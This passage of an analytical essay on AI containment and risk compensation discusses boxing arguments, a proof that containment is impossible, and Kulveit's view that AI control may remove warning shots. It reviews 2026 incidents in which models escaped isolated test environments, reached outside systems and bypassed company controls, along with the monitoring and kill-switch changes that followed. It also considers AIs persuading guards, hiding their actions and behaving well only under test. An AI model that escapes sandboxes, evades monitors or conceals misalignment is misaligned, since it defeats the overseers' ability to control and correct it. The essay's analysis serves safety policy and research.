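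Chalmers then argued that a perfectly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless. People can learn from a simulation only by observing it, and whatever they observe can influence them. They would also want a way to let the AI out, since many of its benefits would come from access to the world. He thought that an AI far more intelligent than people would find a way to persuade them to let it out. To prevent this, the developers would have to keep information about people from reaching the AI as well. Modern developers instead train their models on vast amounts of human writing.

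Human-run infrastructure is less vulnerable to persuasion than a sealed computer. An AI might persuade one guard to open a sealed computer, but persuading one person cannot remove its need for miners, chip engineers and line workers, because the machines that would replace them do not exist yet. An AI could still try to influence the few people who decide whether to cut the power. Chalmers's point about benefits also applies, since companies may remove the barrier by automating these jobs for profit, without any persuasion from an AI.

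Chalmers still thought that developers should use simulated worlds. He expected simulation to work for a while on early, less capable systems, and thought it was almost certainly safer than starting with robots. He also warned that if the simulated systems were conscious, switching them all off would be a form of genocide, and suggested slowing the simulation down instead. An official who took the possibility of consciousness seriously might hesitate to cut the power to a data centre.

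In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a narrower proposal, an "oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this kind of AI would be a considerable challenge to control. An answer can do harm once somebody acts on it, and being able to cut the oracle's power does not make the answer safer. For example, if a government followed an oracle's bad advice on a pandemic, people might die before anyone thought of switching the oracle off.

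Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the related objection that a system boxed tightly enough to be safe would be too limited to be useful. This objection does not apply to keeping infrastructure dependent on people, because an AI that relies on human workers for power can still write software, run a company or design drugs. The barrier therefore takes away little of the AI's usefulness, but that could make risk compensation more likely.

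The simple rule for deployment shows why. In the earlier example, a developer expected a benefit of 2 from a system with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. Suppose a tight box would stop 90% of disasters but reduce the benefit to 0.5. The expected loss would be 1, which is more than the benefit, so the developer would not release the system. A power cut-off that stopped the same share of disasters would leave the benefit at 2, which is more than the expected loss, so the developer would release the system.

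Infrastructure has one clear advantage over a box as a safeguard, because every developer's AI needs human labour, even if it was built by people with no interest in safety. A perfect box protects people only from the AI inside it, and another developer could build a similar system and connect it to the internet.

### A mathematical argument against containment

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

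Alfonseca and colleagues define an AI as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to recognise harmful programs. Suppose somebody had written a perfect harm checker that always gave the right answer. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program, T, that cannot hurt anyone while it runs.
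2. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Ask the harm checker about the new program. Its answer also reveals whether T stops.

This would work for any T, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on most real barriers. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about a great many. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state programs ever stopped.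 An online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases in 2024, even though the general problem is unsolvable.

The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the strategy to allow everything harmless. A safeguard that sometimes stops a harmless program does not have to solve the halting problem. A household fuse cuts the current without determining whether it would have started a fire, and a developer can switch off a computer after an hour without knowing whether its program would have stopped by itself.

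Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove some programs safe, such as those used in train scheduling, by restricting what they can do. They do not think this would help with superintelligence, which would need to respond to the whole complexity of the world. They point out that people use smartphones confidently without a formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence.

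AI's dependence on human labour involves no prediction about programs, so the theorem does not apply to it. Deciding to cut the power does require people to judge whether an AI is dangerous. No method of judging this can be infallible, but a regulator needs to know how often people would be wrong, and the theorem does not establish that.

### The doomed climber

A barrier might also do harm by working for a while and then failing. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because she would climb higher and then fall further.

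They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. AI is likely to be more powerful at its first failure if people add safeguards than if they do not.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

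Together, these premises imply that people should not add safeguards to AI. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to every safety measure, since some, such as sterilising surgical instruments, do not allow the thing being made safe to become more dangerous later. They present the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

The climber argument differs from risk compensation because nobody has to become less careful. In Trammell's model, a safeguard does harm by leading the developer to build a more capable system. The climber argument instead assumes that AI becomes more powerful with or without the safeguard, which only postpones the first failure. If developers also took more risk because of the safeguard, the first failure could come sooner but with a more powerful AI.

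### Whether failure is certain

The optimists, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call them, reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a failure is 10% every year. The chance of at least one failure within 50 years is then about 99.5%. If the yearly chance starts at 10% but halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 19%.

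Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that the risk can keep falling. They argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as programmers, regulators or physical devices that shut down power. They also think safety requires much more precision than destruction, since a powerful system can do great damage almost at random. They compare achieving safety to throwing darts, where hitting the board is fairly easy, hitting the bullseye is harder, and hitting its centre is harder still.

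Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that the abilities of more capable AI, which optimists might expect to help make AI safe, could also do harm. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, danger would sometimes outweigh safety by chance, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they do not make failure certain within any particular period. If unreliable people and equipment kept the annual risk of failure from falling below 0.1%, for example, a failure would happen eventually, but the chance of one within a century could be less than 10%. That would leave time to improve alignment or to stop building more powerful systems.

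### Whether later failures are worse

The second premise has some support from the history of nuclear reactors, which became harder to contain as they grew. AI might likewise become harder to contain as it depends less on people. People might be able to recover from a failure while AI still needed millions of workers, but might not once it was self-sufficient.

But harm cannot keep increasing if human extinction is the worst possible outcome. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, falling from further up makes little difference. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede this about the climber but think AI might be different, since it could also enslave and torture people. They say that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI reaches a level at which a failure might be fatal.

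Another response, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call mitigation, is to accept that AI will fail but make the failure less harmful, as a safety net would for the climber. A power cut-off has a close to identical purpose. They do not object to ordinary mitigation unless it encourages faster development of more powerful AI. However, they argue that many such measures also affect when failures happen, and a measure that delays a failure may allow it to do more damage.

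Suppose the damage from a failure doubles with every year of AI development. If a cut-off delays the first failure by two years, the damage will be four times as great unless the cut-off also limits it. The cut-off must therefore prevent more than three quarters of that damage for the delayed failure to do less harm than the earlier one would have done.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne add that mitigation could do harm by making the timing of a failure less predictable. If the damage a failure would cause doubles every year, a failure that is certain to happen in year five causes 32 times the damage it would have caused at the start. If the failure is equally likely in year three or year seven, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is 68 times the starting level, because the later failure is so much worse. They do not show that power cut-offs would make the timing of failures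 vary in this way.

They also describe a safeguard to which their argument might not apply. If the cliff had handles fixed to it, the climber could use them to climb, but she could also grab them as she fell, so she might climb higher and still be hurt less. A reliable power cut-off could be similar, since it could stop some incidents before they became disasters and limit the damage from others. AI's ordinary dependence on human labour is less like the handles, because it may do little to stop a system that has already decided to do harm.

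### Whether the first failure is the right one to count

The third premise is most plausible when AI keeps becoming more powerful. If a regulator adds a cut-off and also limits how capable AI can become, postponing the first failure does not mean AI will be much more powerful when it happens. Without that limit, AI could be more powerful at its first failure simply because the cut-off ended smaller incidents before they killed 10,000 people.

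However, counting only the first failure can be misleading. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If only the village can be protected, protecting it makes the first successful attack much larger but still saves 2,000 lives. If later AI disasters would happen anyway, preventing the first one is worthwhile for the same reason.

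They respond that nobody can be sure the later disasters would happen anyway. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing accidents could also bring the worst disaster closer, because an AI industry that looked safe would attract more funding and develop faster. This risk compensation by investors is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how large the effect would be.

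Critics could also say that delaying an AI's failure is worthwhile because the AI would do enough good in the meantime. It might cure serious diseases or prevent a nuclear war. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne regard this as a gamble, since a system that can cure diseases may also be able to create them.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's weakest reply is to the objection that people learn more from worse failures. A climber who breaks her ankle might take more care afterwards than one who only bruises it, so a more serious first failure could prevent later ones. They answer that if chalk does harm on one climb, it does harm on every climb. But that assumes each climb is like the last, which the critic denies. They concede in a footnote that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks one large failure would end all climbing for good.

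The fourth premise is harder to accept when applied to safeguards, though it seems harmless in general. Few people would defend an action that they expected to make things worse overall, but applying the premise to safeguards could mean leaving thousands of people to die in an accident that a power cut might have prevented, based on a prediction about what AI would do years later.

### Safeguards that remove warning shots

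The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued against some safeguards in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), using a similar idea about learning. "AI control" means restricting and monitoring AI systems so that developers can use them safely even if they are misaligned. Kulveit thought these measures might prevent the moderate failures that would persuade people to act.

He expected AI control to make little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is failing, he expected control to make moderately large warning shots less likely, and ineffective warnings and a complete AI takeover more likely.

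Kulveit argued that society already has many ways of resisting a takeover. For example, an AI would find it difficult to overthrow the Chinese government, as anyone else would. He therefore thought that in most cases where AI control stopped a misaligned system, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, and the public would have seen what happened. An AI company that stopped the system privately might say only that its safety measures had worked as intended, since a full account could threaten the company's future.

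Kulveit compared this to aviation, where people knew about some hazards for years but governments acted only after passengers died. He also imagined a dam that could hold back a 10-year flood but not a 50-year one, and worried that it would encourage people to build beside the river, as levees do.

A dam can have two separate effects. People may build closer to the river because they feel protected, which is risk compensation. Even if nobody moved, the dam would also stop the regular small floods that reminded people of the danger. Research on levees supports the first effect, but it does not show that small AI accidents would make governments more careful.

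Kulveit said his argument was mostly a guess and did not apply to all boxing. He thought boxes based on formal methods or theory were more likely to keep working as AI became more capable.

### Which failures would be useful warnings

One reader of Kulveit's post asked what kind of event he had in mind. To support his argument, it would have to be an event that AI control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response from society, and that carried so little risk of a larger catastrophe that the warning was worth having.

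The clearest example the reader could think of was a fairly weak AI that escaped and tried to gain power. It would have less than about a 1% chance of getting far, but the obvious damage it caused would alarm people more than a company's report of a failed escape. The reader thought this was unlikely, because an AI capable of planning would probably wait until it had a good chance of success. If it misbehaved secretly inside a company, nobody outside would notice. Monitoring might then be the only way to get any warning.

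Kulveit distrusted this reasoning because people cannot list in advance all the ways AI might fail. He expected accidents to range fairly smoothly from small to catastrophic, and thought control would shift the balance towards the largest. His critic expected almost no public accidents, especially fatal ones, until it was too late to respond. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that visible accidents can come earlier than the critic expected, although it killed nobody.

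They also disagreed about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. Kulveit, like Guest and colleagues, thought it had been a useful warning. The reader doubted that Sydney had changed society's response much. Another reader expected governments to act only after large numbers of people lost their jobs, by which time it might be too late.

One commenter also objected on moral grounds, saying it was wrong to let a medium-sized disaster happen because of a prediction about how people would react. Kulveit replied that he was not advocating deliberate warning shots. The commenter answered that Kulveit was still arguing against preventing them, and compared this to refusing to build a dam for families already living beside a river because other families might move there later.

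Another commenter tested how far Kulveit would take the argument that public accidents are useful. By that reasoning, developers could let anyone download and run AI capable of acting independently. This would probably cause more visible trouble than a single escaped system, and researchers could also study it. The commenter thought this would kill many people and make it much harder to slow AI development afterwards.

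Kulveit's argument applies less strongly to physical chokepoints than to monitoring inside a company. Cutting the power to a large data centre would be hard to hide, because customers would lose service and grid operators would see demand fall. The shutdown could itself be a warning shot, but officials might draw the wrong lesson from it. Like the NASA managers who took comfort from the space shuttle's backup seals, they might conclude that the barrier worked and that stricter rules were unnecessary.

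Governments can also look for warning signs before a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework with five levels of severity for signs that people are losing control of AI. These signs might appear first in research, then in products, and finally across many systems. The crucial step is from level three, where people can still reverse the problem, to level four, where they may be losing the ability to do so, perhaps because the AI is concealing what it does.

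This would address part of Kulveit's worry if companies had to report incidents that their safeguards stopped, in enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious each one was. Even then, governments might not respond to a report as strongly as to a disaster. The institute's framework also depends on people recognising the signs, which is difficult when an AI behaves normally most of the time.

### Buying time for alignment

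The strongest argument for containment is that it gives researchers more time to work on alignment. A reader who challenged Kulveit thought that control could help even without producing a warning shot, because developers might catch misaligned systems often enough to understand what had gone wrong, or get useful alignment research from systems they did not trust. Kulveit doubted that misaligned systems would do this research well.

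An AI's dependence on human labour reveals little about its goals, but it may give people more time in which they can still correct their mistakes. How useful that time is depends on how long the dependence lasts and what researchers do in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment each year. A barrier that lasts ten years gives them about a 65% chance of solving it in time. If developers trust the barrier and spend less on alignment, so that the annual chance falls to 5%, the chance of solving it in time falls to about 40%. The barrier would have to last more than 20 years to bring it back to 65%. The calculation also assumes that AI does no irreversible harm while the research continues.

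Containment is valuable when it supplements alignment work, but much less so when developers use it as a reason to postpone that work. Kulveit expected AI control to divert some resources from alignment, but he did not estimate how much and did not think this was its most important effect.

### False reassurance from alignment

Alignment work can also make people overconfident. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox*, the organisation's founding engineer, James, argues that models that look safe encourage careless design. When an AI company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, other developers may conclude that they can leave security controls out of products built with it.

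A well-behaved model may not know how people are using its answers. James compares it to a bank teller who follows every rule but unknowingly carries out one step of a fraud. Besides relying on the teller's honesty, a bank uses systems that look for unusual transactions. James wants AI products to have similar protection, such as limits on the data a program can reach. He regards power, computing resources and network access as the strongest points of control.

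The risk compensation comes from people who build on a model, rather than from the company that trained it. James gives no data on how often this happens. He also exaggerates what physical controls can do when he describes a superintelligent AI without access to the real world as a model spinning in a vacuum. As Chalmers pointed out, an AI with no effect on the world would be useless, so developers will give it some access.

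False reassurance about alignment may be harder to correct than false reassurance about a power cut-off. Engineers can test a circuit breaker by opening it and checking that the computers stop, but a misaligned model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. However, good alignment could remain useful when nobody is monitoring the AI, or after it has spread beyond any one power supply.

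Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute makes a broader criticism in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He thinks the main danger from superintelligence is the destructive power it would make available, whoever controlled it. For example, it might help a small group design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An aligned AI might refuse, but somebody else could build or modify one that would help. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to create a pandemic.

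Nielsen believes alignment work can increase this danger by making AI easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which Nielsen thinks helped start the race to build superintelligence. The timing fits his account, but ChatGPT was also more useful and easier to use than earlier chatbots, so better alignment was only one possible cause of its success.

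He calls it a fallacy to confuse controlling superintelligence with being safe from it. The distinction applies to physical chokepoints as well as alignment. A government might be able to disconnect every data centre in its territory and still fail to stop a terrorist who had already used an AI to design a weapon. Someone could also deliberately use AI to cause harm while every worker at the power station did their job as usual.

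Nielsen does not recommend abandoning alignment, which he accepts prevents many problems, but he wants more people to work on public institutions and defences outside the AI companies. He also doubts that people could simply turn off a harmful superintelligence, since even Facebook and X would be hard to switch off if they turned out to be bad for society.

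## What AI developers have done when they trusted a barrier

AI companies have published their safety rules, their reasons for releasing or withholding particular models, and accounts of what went wrong in 2026. These documents are the most direct evidence of how developers behave when they gain or lose a safeguard. However, the companies wrote most of them about themselves. Nearly all the safeguards involved were also software, such as filters and sealed test environments, so the evidence applies to power plants and chip factories only by analogy.

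### How safety frameworks tie release to safeguards

Several AI companies have written frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In each framework, the company names abilities that would worry it, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it would require for a model that had them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced this version,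 predicted that safety would depend more on having the right safeguards as models became more capable.

A rule like this makes it very important to estimate a safeguard's strength correctly. For example, a developer willing to accept a 2% chance of disaster might release a more dangerous model because it wrongly believes its safeguards have reduced the risk to that level.

OpenAI's framework does not give a figure like the 2% in this example. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on a forum, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance. Outsiders cannot easily tell how good a safeguard has to be before OpenAI relies on it.

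Anthropic used to have a similar rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under the same rule, as set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had the required safeguards and had checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

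The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 relies more on judgement. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards. It no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do, because it thinks the least careful companies would then set the pace. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it remains free to pause at any other time.

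The new policy resembles the simple rule for deployment, so an overrated safeguard can still justify a release that should not happen. The policy partly protects against gradual cutbacks, because Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described and should try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had them. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

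OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities.

One reading is that the safeguards worked. OpenAI identified the danger, announced it, and kept the most dangerous functions away from most users. Most people who want Astra have no interest in hacking, and withholding the whole model would have denied them its other benefits. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

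The other reading is that this is how an overrated safeguard would let a riskier system into the world. OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a Critical model without strong safeguards, so the public's safety now depends on how well those safeguards work. If users learn to get round the refusals, or somebody steals the model, people could be in more danger than if OpenAI had released only weaker models. Refusing users' requests also does little to stop a model from attacking a system unprompted.

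The facts of the release fit both readings. They show that safeguards affect what a company releases, which is the first step in risk compensation. To estimate the offset, a researcher would also need to know how often the restrictions fail and what OpenAI would have released without them.

### Fewer approvals inside a sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. It ordinarily asks the user's permission before doing anything that might cause damage. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and the websites it can reach. The agent can work within these limits without asking. Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

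This is a documented case of a developer using containment to replace a human check. But Anthropic intended the change and had a safety argument for it, since people who have to approve one command after another may stop reading them. The company measured the change by counting requests rather than accidents, so its figure does not show whether users became safer.

That depends on how well the sandbox works compared with the checks it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts ten harmful commands a year and a bored user catches three, so seven get through. The table compares what happens if the user installs a sandbox and stops checking with what happens if they install it and keep checking as well as before. It assumes that the sandbox and the user make mistakes independently.

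| Harmful commands the sandbox blocks | Get through if the user keeps checking | Get through if the user stops | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 5 | 43% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 8 | 171% |

The user makes the same change in every row, but the result ranges from a trivial loss to net harm. Without the old checks, the user is better off only if the sandbox blocks more than 30% of harmful commands, the share the user used to catch.

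In 2024, Anthropic made a similar plan for some customers, such as safety testers, who it expected would need weaker filters than everyone else. It would vet these customers carefully, and it called the vetting a "compensating control" for the change to its usual safeguards.

OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains a model, because it cannot yet rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm. Alignment becomes more important later, when the model has more access to the outside world. Some reliance on containment is unavoidable, since researchers have to run a model to find out how it behaves. It would become risk compensation if trust in the sandbox led OpenAI to train a more dangerous model, or to accept weaker evidence of alignment, than it otherwise would. OpenAI says it has recently started requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

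Trammell has suggested that alignment techniques may already have had this effect. Training on human feedback makes a model more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and possibly more dangerous, models. He offers no data for this. The same training may also have made the models more capable, but that is a separate effect. Testing his suggestion would require knowing which models the companies would have held back without the technique.

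### When isolation failed

In 2026, AI models at several companies reached real organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. These are clear cases of false reassurance, but they are risk compensation only if the companies had relaxed other safeguards because they trusted the isolation.

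OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models in the July incident were operating "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". Testing is a good reason to reduce them, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But they would not sensibly remove those refusals unless they expected something else to prevent harm, and the test environment had controls meant to do so. Trust in the environment's isolation probably made the test seem acceptable, although OpenAI's explanation mentions only the need for testing.

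OpenAI also had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on employees' use of the most advanced models and on its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company considered these activities the most dangerous because they could combine a capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

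If OpenAI judged danger partly by what a model could reach, it would have considered a run safer when it believed the run was isolated, and might have monitored it less. That would be risk compensation based on false reassurance. However, OpenAI does not give this as the reason for the gaps in monitoring, and the computing power that monitoring requires could explain them equally well. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

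OpenAI may also have put growth ahead of safety. California sued the company in the autumn, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that put growth first. If he is right, OpenAI might have skipped the same precautions even if it had not trusted its test environments. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

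*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as the result of a mistake in setting up the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position. People who set up a test incorrectly may believe in a barrier that is not there, but this does not show that the belief led them to take more risk. Neither Anthropic nor Meta appears to have said whether it relaxed other safeguards because it assumed its models were isolated.

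The evidence of compensation is therefore only suggestive, as it was for the Deepwater Horizon. The evidence here is slightly better in one respect, because OpenAI has confirmed that a second safeguard was weaker than usual when the first one failed.

### Pauses and new requirements

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models for research that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then decided which work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

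OpenAI then strengthened its isolation and required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If the monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI had earlier paused employees' use of another new model that had bypassed the company's controls, and rebuilt the safeguards before continuing.

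The August changes did not make isolation reliable. In September, another model in training gained limited access to the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this time monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

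In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too. This avoids one weakness of an ordinary emergency switch, which can break without anybody noticing.

But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or the monitoring system has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something suspicious, and then gave staff up to 30 minutes to investigate. Even if both targets were met, about an hour could pass before Control Room received any instruction. A regulator who had heard only the 35-second figure might greatly overestimate how quickly OpenAI could stop a model.

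These changes are what one would expect if OpenAI had previously monitored less because it trusted isolation. When it lost that trust, it monitored more and demanded better evidence of alignment. It now says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. But a company that had never relaxed its other precautions might make the same changes after learning that its models were more dangerous than it had thought. OpenAI received early evidence of Astra's abilities at about the same time, and gave this as another reason for the August pause.

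The incidents also suggest that a failure can be a useful warning shot without being a disaster. Kulveit worried that AI control would prevent the moderate failures that persuade people to act. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, yet it was followed by pauses, new rules and a lawsuit. OpenAI has also given four independent organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Kulveit was also concerned that companies would keep quiet about failures their safeguards had caught. OpenAI's disclosure of the September incident is evidence against that.

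However, not every slowdown was a response to an incident. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next major model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If his account is right, developers can become more cautious without an incident of their own to prompt them, although the year's events had made caution easier to defend.

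By December OpenAI was proposing limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. The proposal would combine safeguards with a cap on capability, as Trammell recommends. But the cap could rise with trust in the safeguards, so misplaced trust could lead directly to more capable AI.

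The first limit in OpenAI's proposal would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so the monitoring that justified passing the limit could later become inadequate, as containment buildings did when reactors grew larger.

### Whether developers count on human labour

A company could argue that its AI is safe partly because the AI cannot run power stations or make chips by itself. The company would naturally make this argument in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI is harder to predict than an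 aircraft or a nuclear plant. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

There is no known example of a developer citing AI's dependence on human labour in such a document. Anthropic's current policy lists the evidence that would probably support a case against dangerous sabotage by misaligned AI:

- internal restrictions and code review that limit the AI's opportunities for sabotage
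- tests showing that the AI lacks the ability to do irreversible damage
- monitoring or restrictions on how the company uses the AI
- evidence that the AI is not inclined to deceive or sabotage its users.

The list does not mention power, chips or repair. The second item comes closest, since an AI that needs people might be unable to make a takeover permanent. But that item is about the AI's capabilities, and Anthropic expects irreversible sabotage to be the kind nobody notices. An AI would not need to generate its own power to secretly alter its successor's training.

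Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. These include claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm if it had. None of the eight mentions human-run infrastructure, though the detailed reasoning behind them could assume it.

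If developers do not cite the barrier, it is less likely to be affecting their formal decisions, but this does not rule out risk compensation. An executive might approve a risky model because he believes people could always unplug it, without writing this down. A company might also have good reasons to leave the argument out. Under the chemical industry's rules, an analyst can count only safeguards that somebody can test and audit, and nobody can test whether the world's miners and chip engineers would stop a rogue AI.

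### What a study would have to measure

To show that a barrier made developers less careful, a researcher would need to know what the developers believed about it, what they did, and what they would have done without it. Useful measures of their behavior include how long they tested a model, how many people monitored it, and how capable it was when they released it. To calculate how much of the barrier's benefit was offset by reduced care, the researcher would also need to know how much the barrier itself reduced the risk.

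The hardest part is finding out what would have happened without the barrier. Suppose a company introduces a power cut-off and then shortens its safety tests from 60 days to 40. If a similar company with no cut-off shortens its tests from 60 days to 45 over the same period, perhaps because its testing software has improved, the cut-off can explain at most 5 of the 20 days. Those 5 days matter only if the shorter tests miss more problems. A good comparison would be hard to find because so few companies build the most advanced AI, and they all respond to one another.

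Some of the necessary records may now exist. Anthropic has to describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards in its Risk Reports. OpenAI's approved safety cases could show whether its staff asked for less evidence of alignment after the company improved its isolation. The outside organisations working at OpenAI can see technical documents and talk to the researchers responsible, so they could compare early drafts of a decision with the final version. They would have to record what people believed at the time, because after a barrier fails, people may wrongly remember having doubted it.

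An experiment could avoid comparing different companies. Researchers could ask people who approve AI models to judge the same imaginary release, but give them different information about the barrier. For example, half could read that AI will need human workers for another 50 years, and the other half that it will need them for only five. If the first group approved the release more often, their belief about human labour would have caused the difference.

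Such an experiment would need almost 400 people in each group, each judging one release, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 60%. Far fewer people make these decisions at AI companies, so the researchers could ask each participant to judge several releases, or recruit engineers and safety staff who do not normally make the final choice. Participants judging imaginary releases would still not feel the pressure of a rival about to launch a better model. The experiment could therefore show whether trust in the barrier changes people's judgement, but not how much it changes what a company does.
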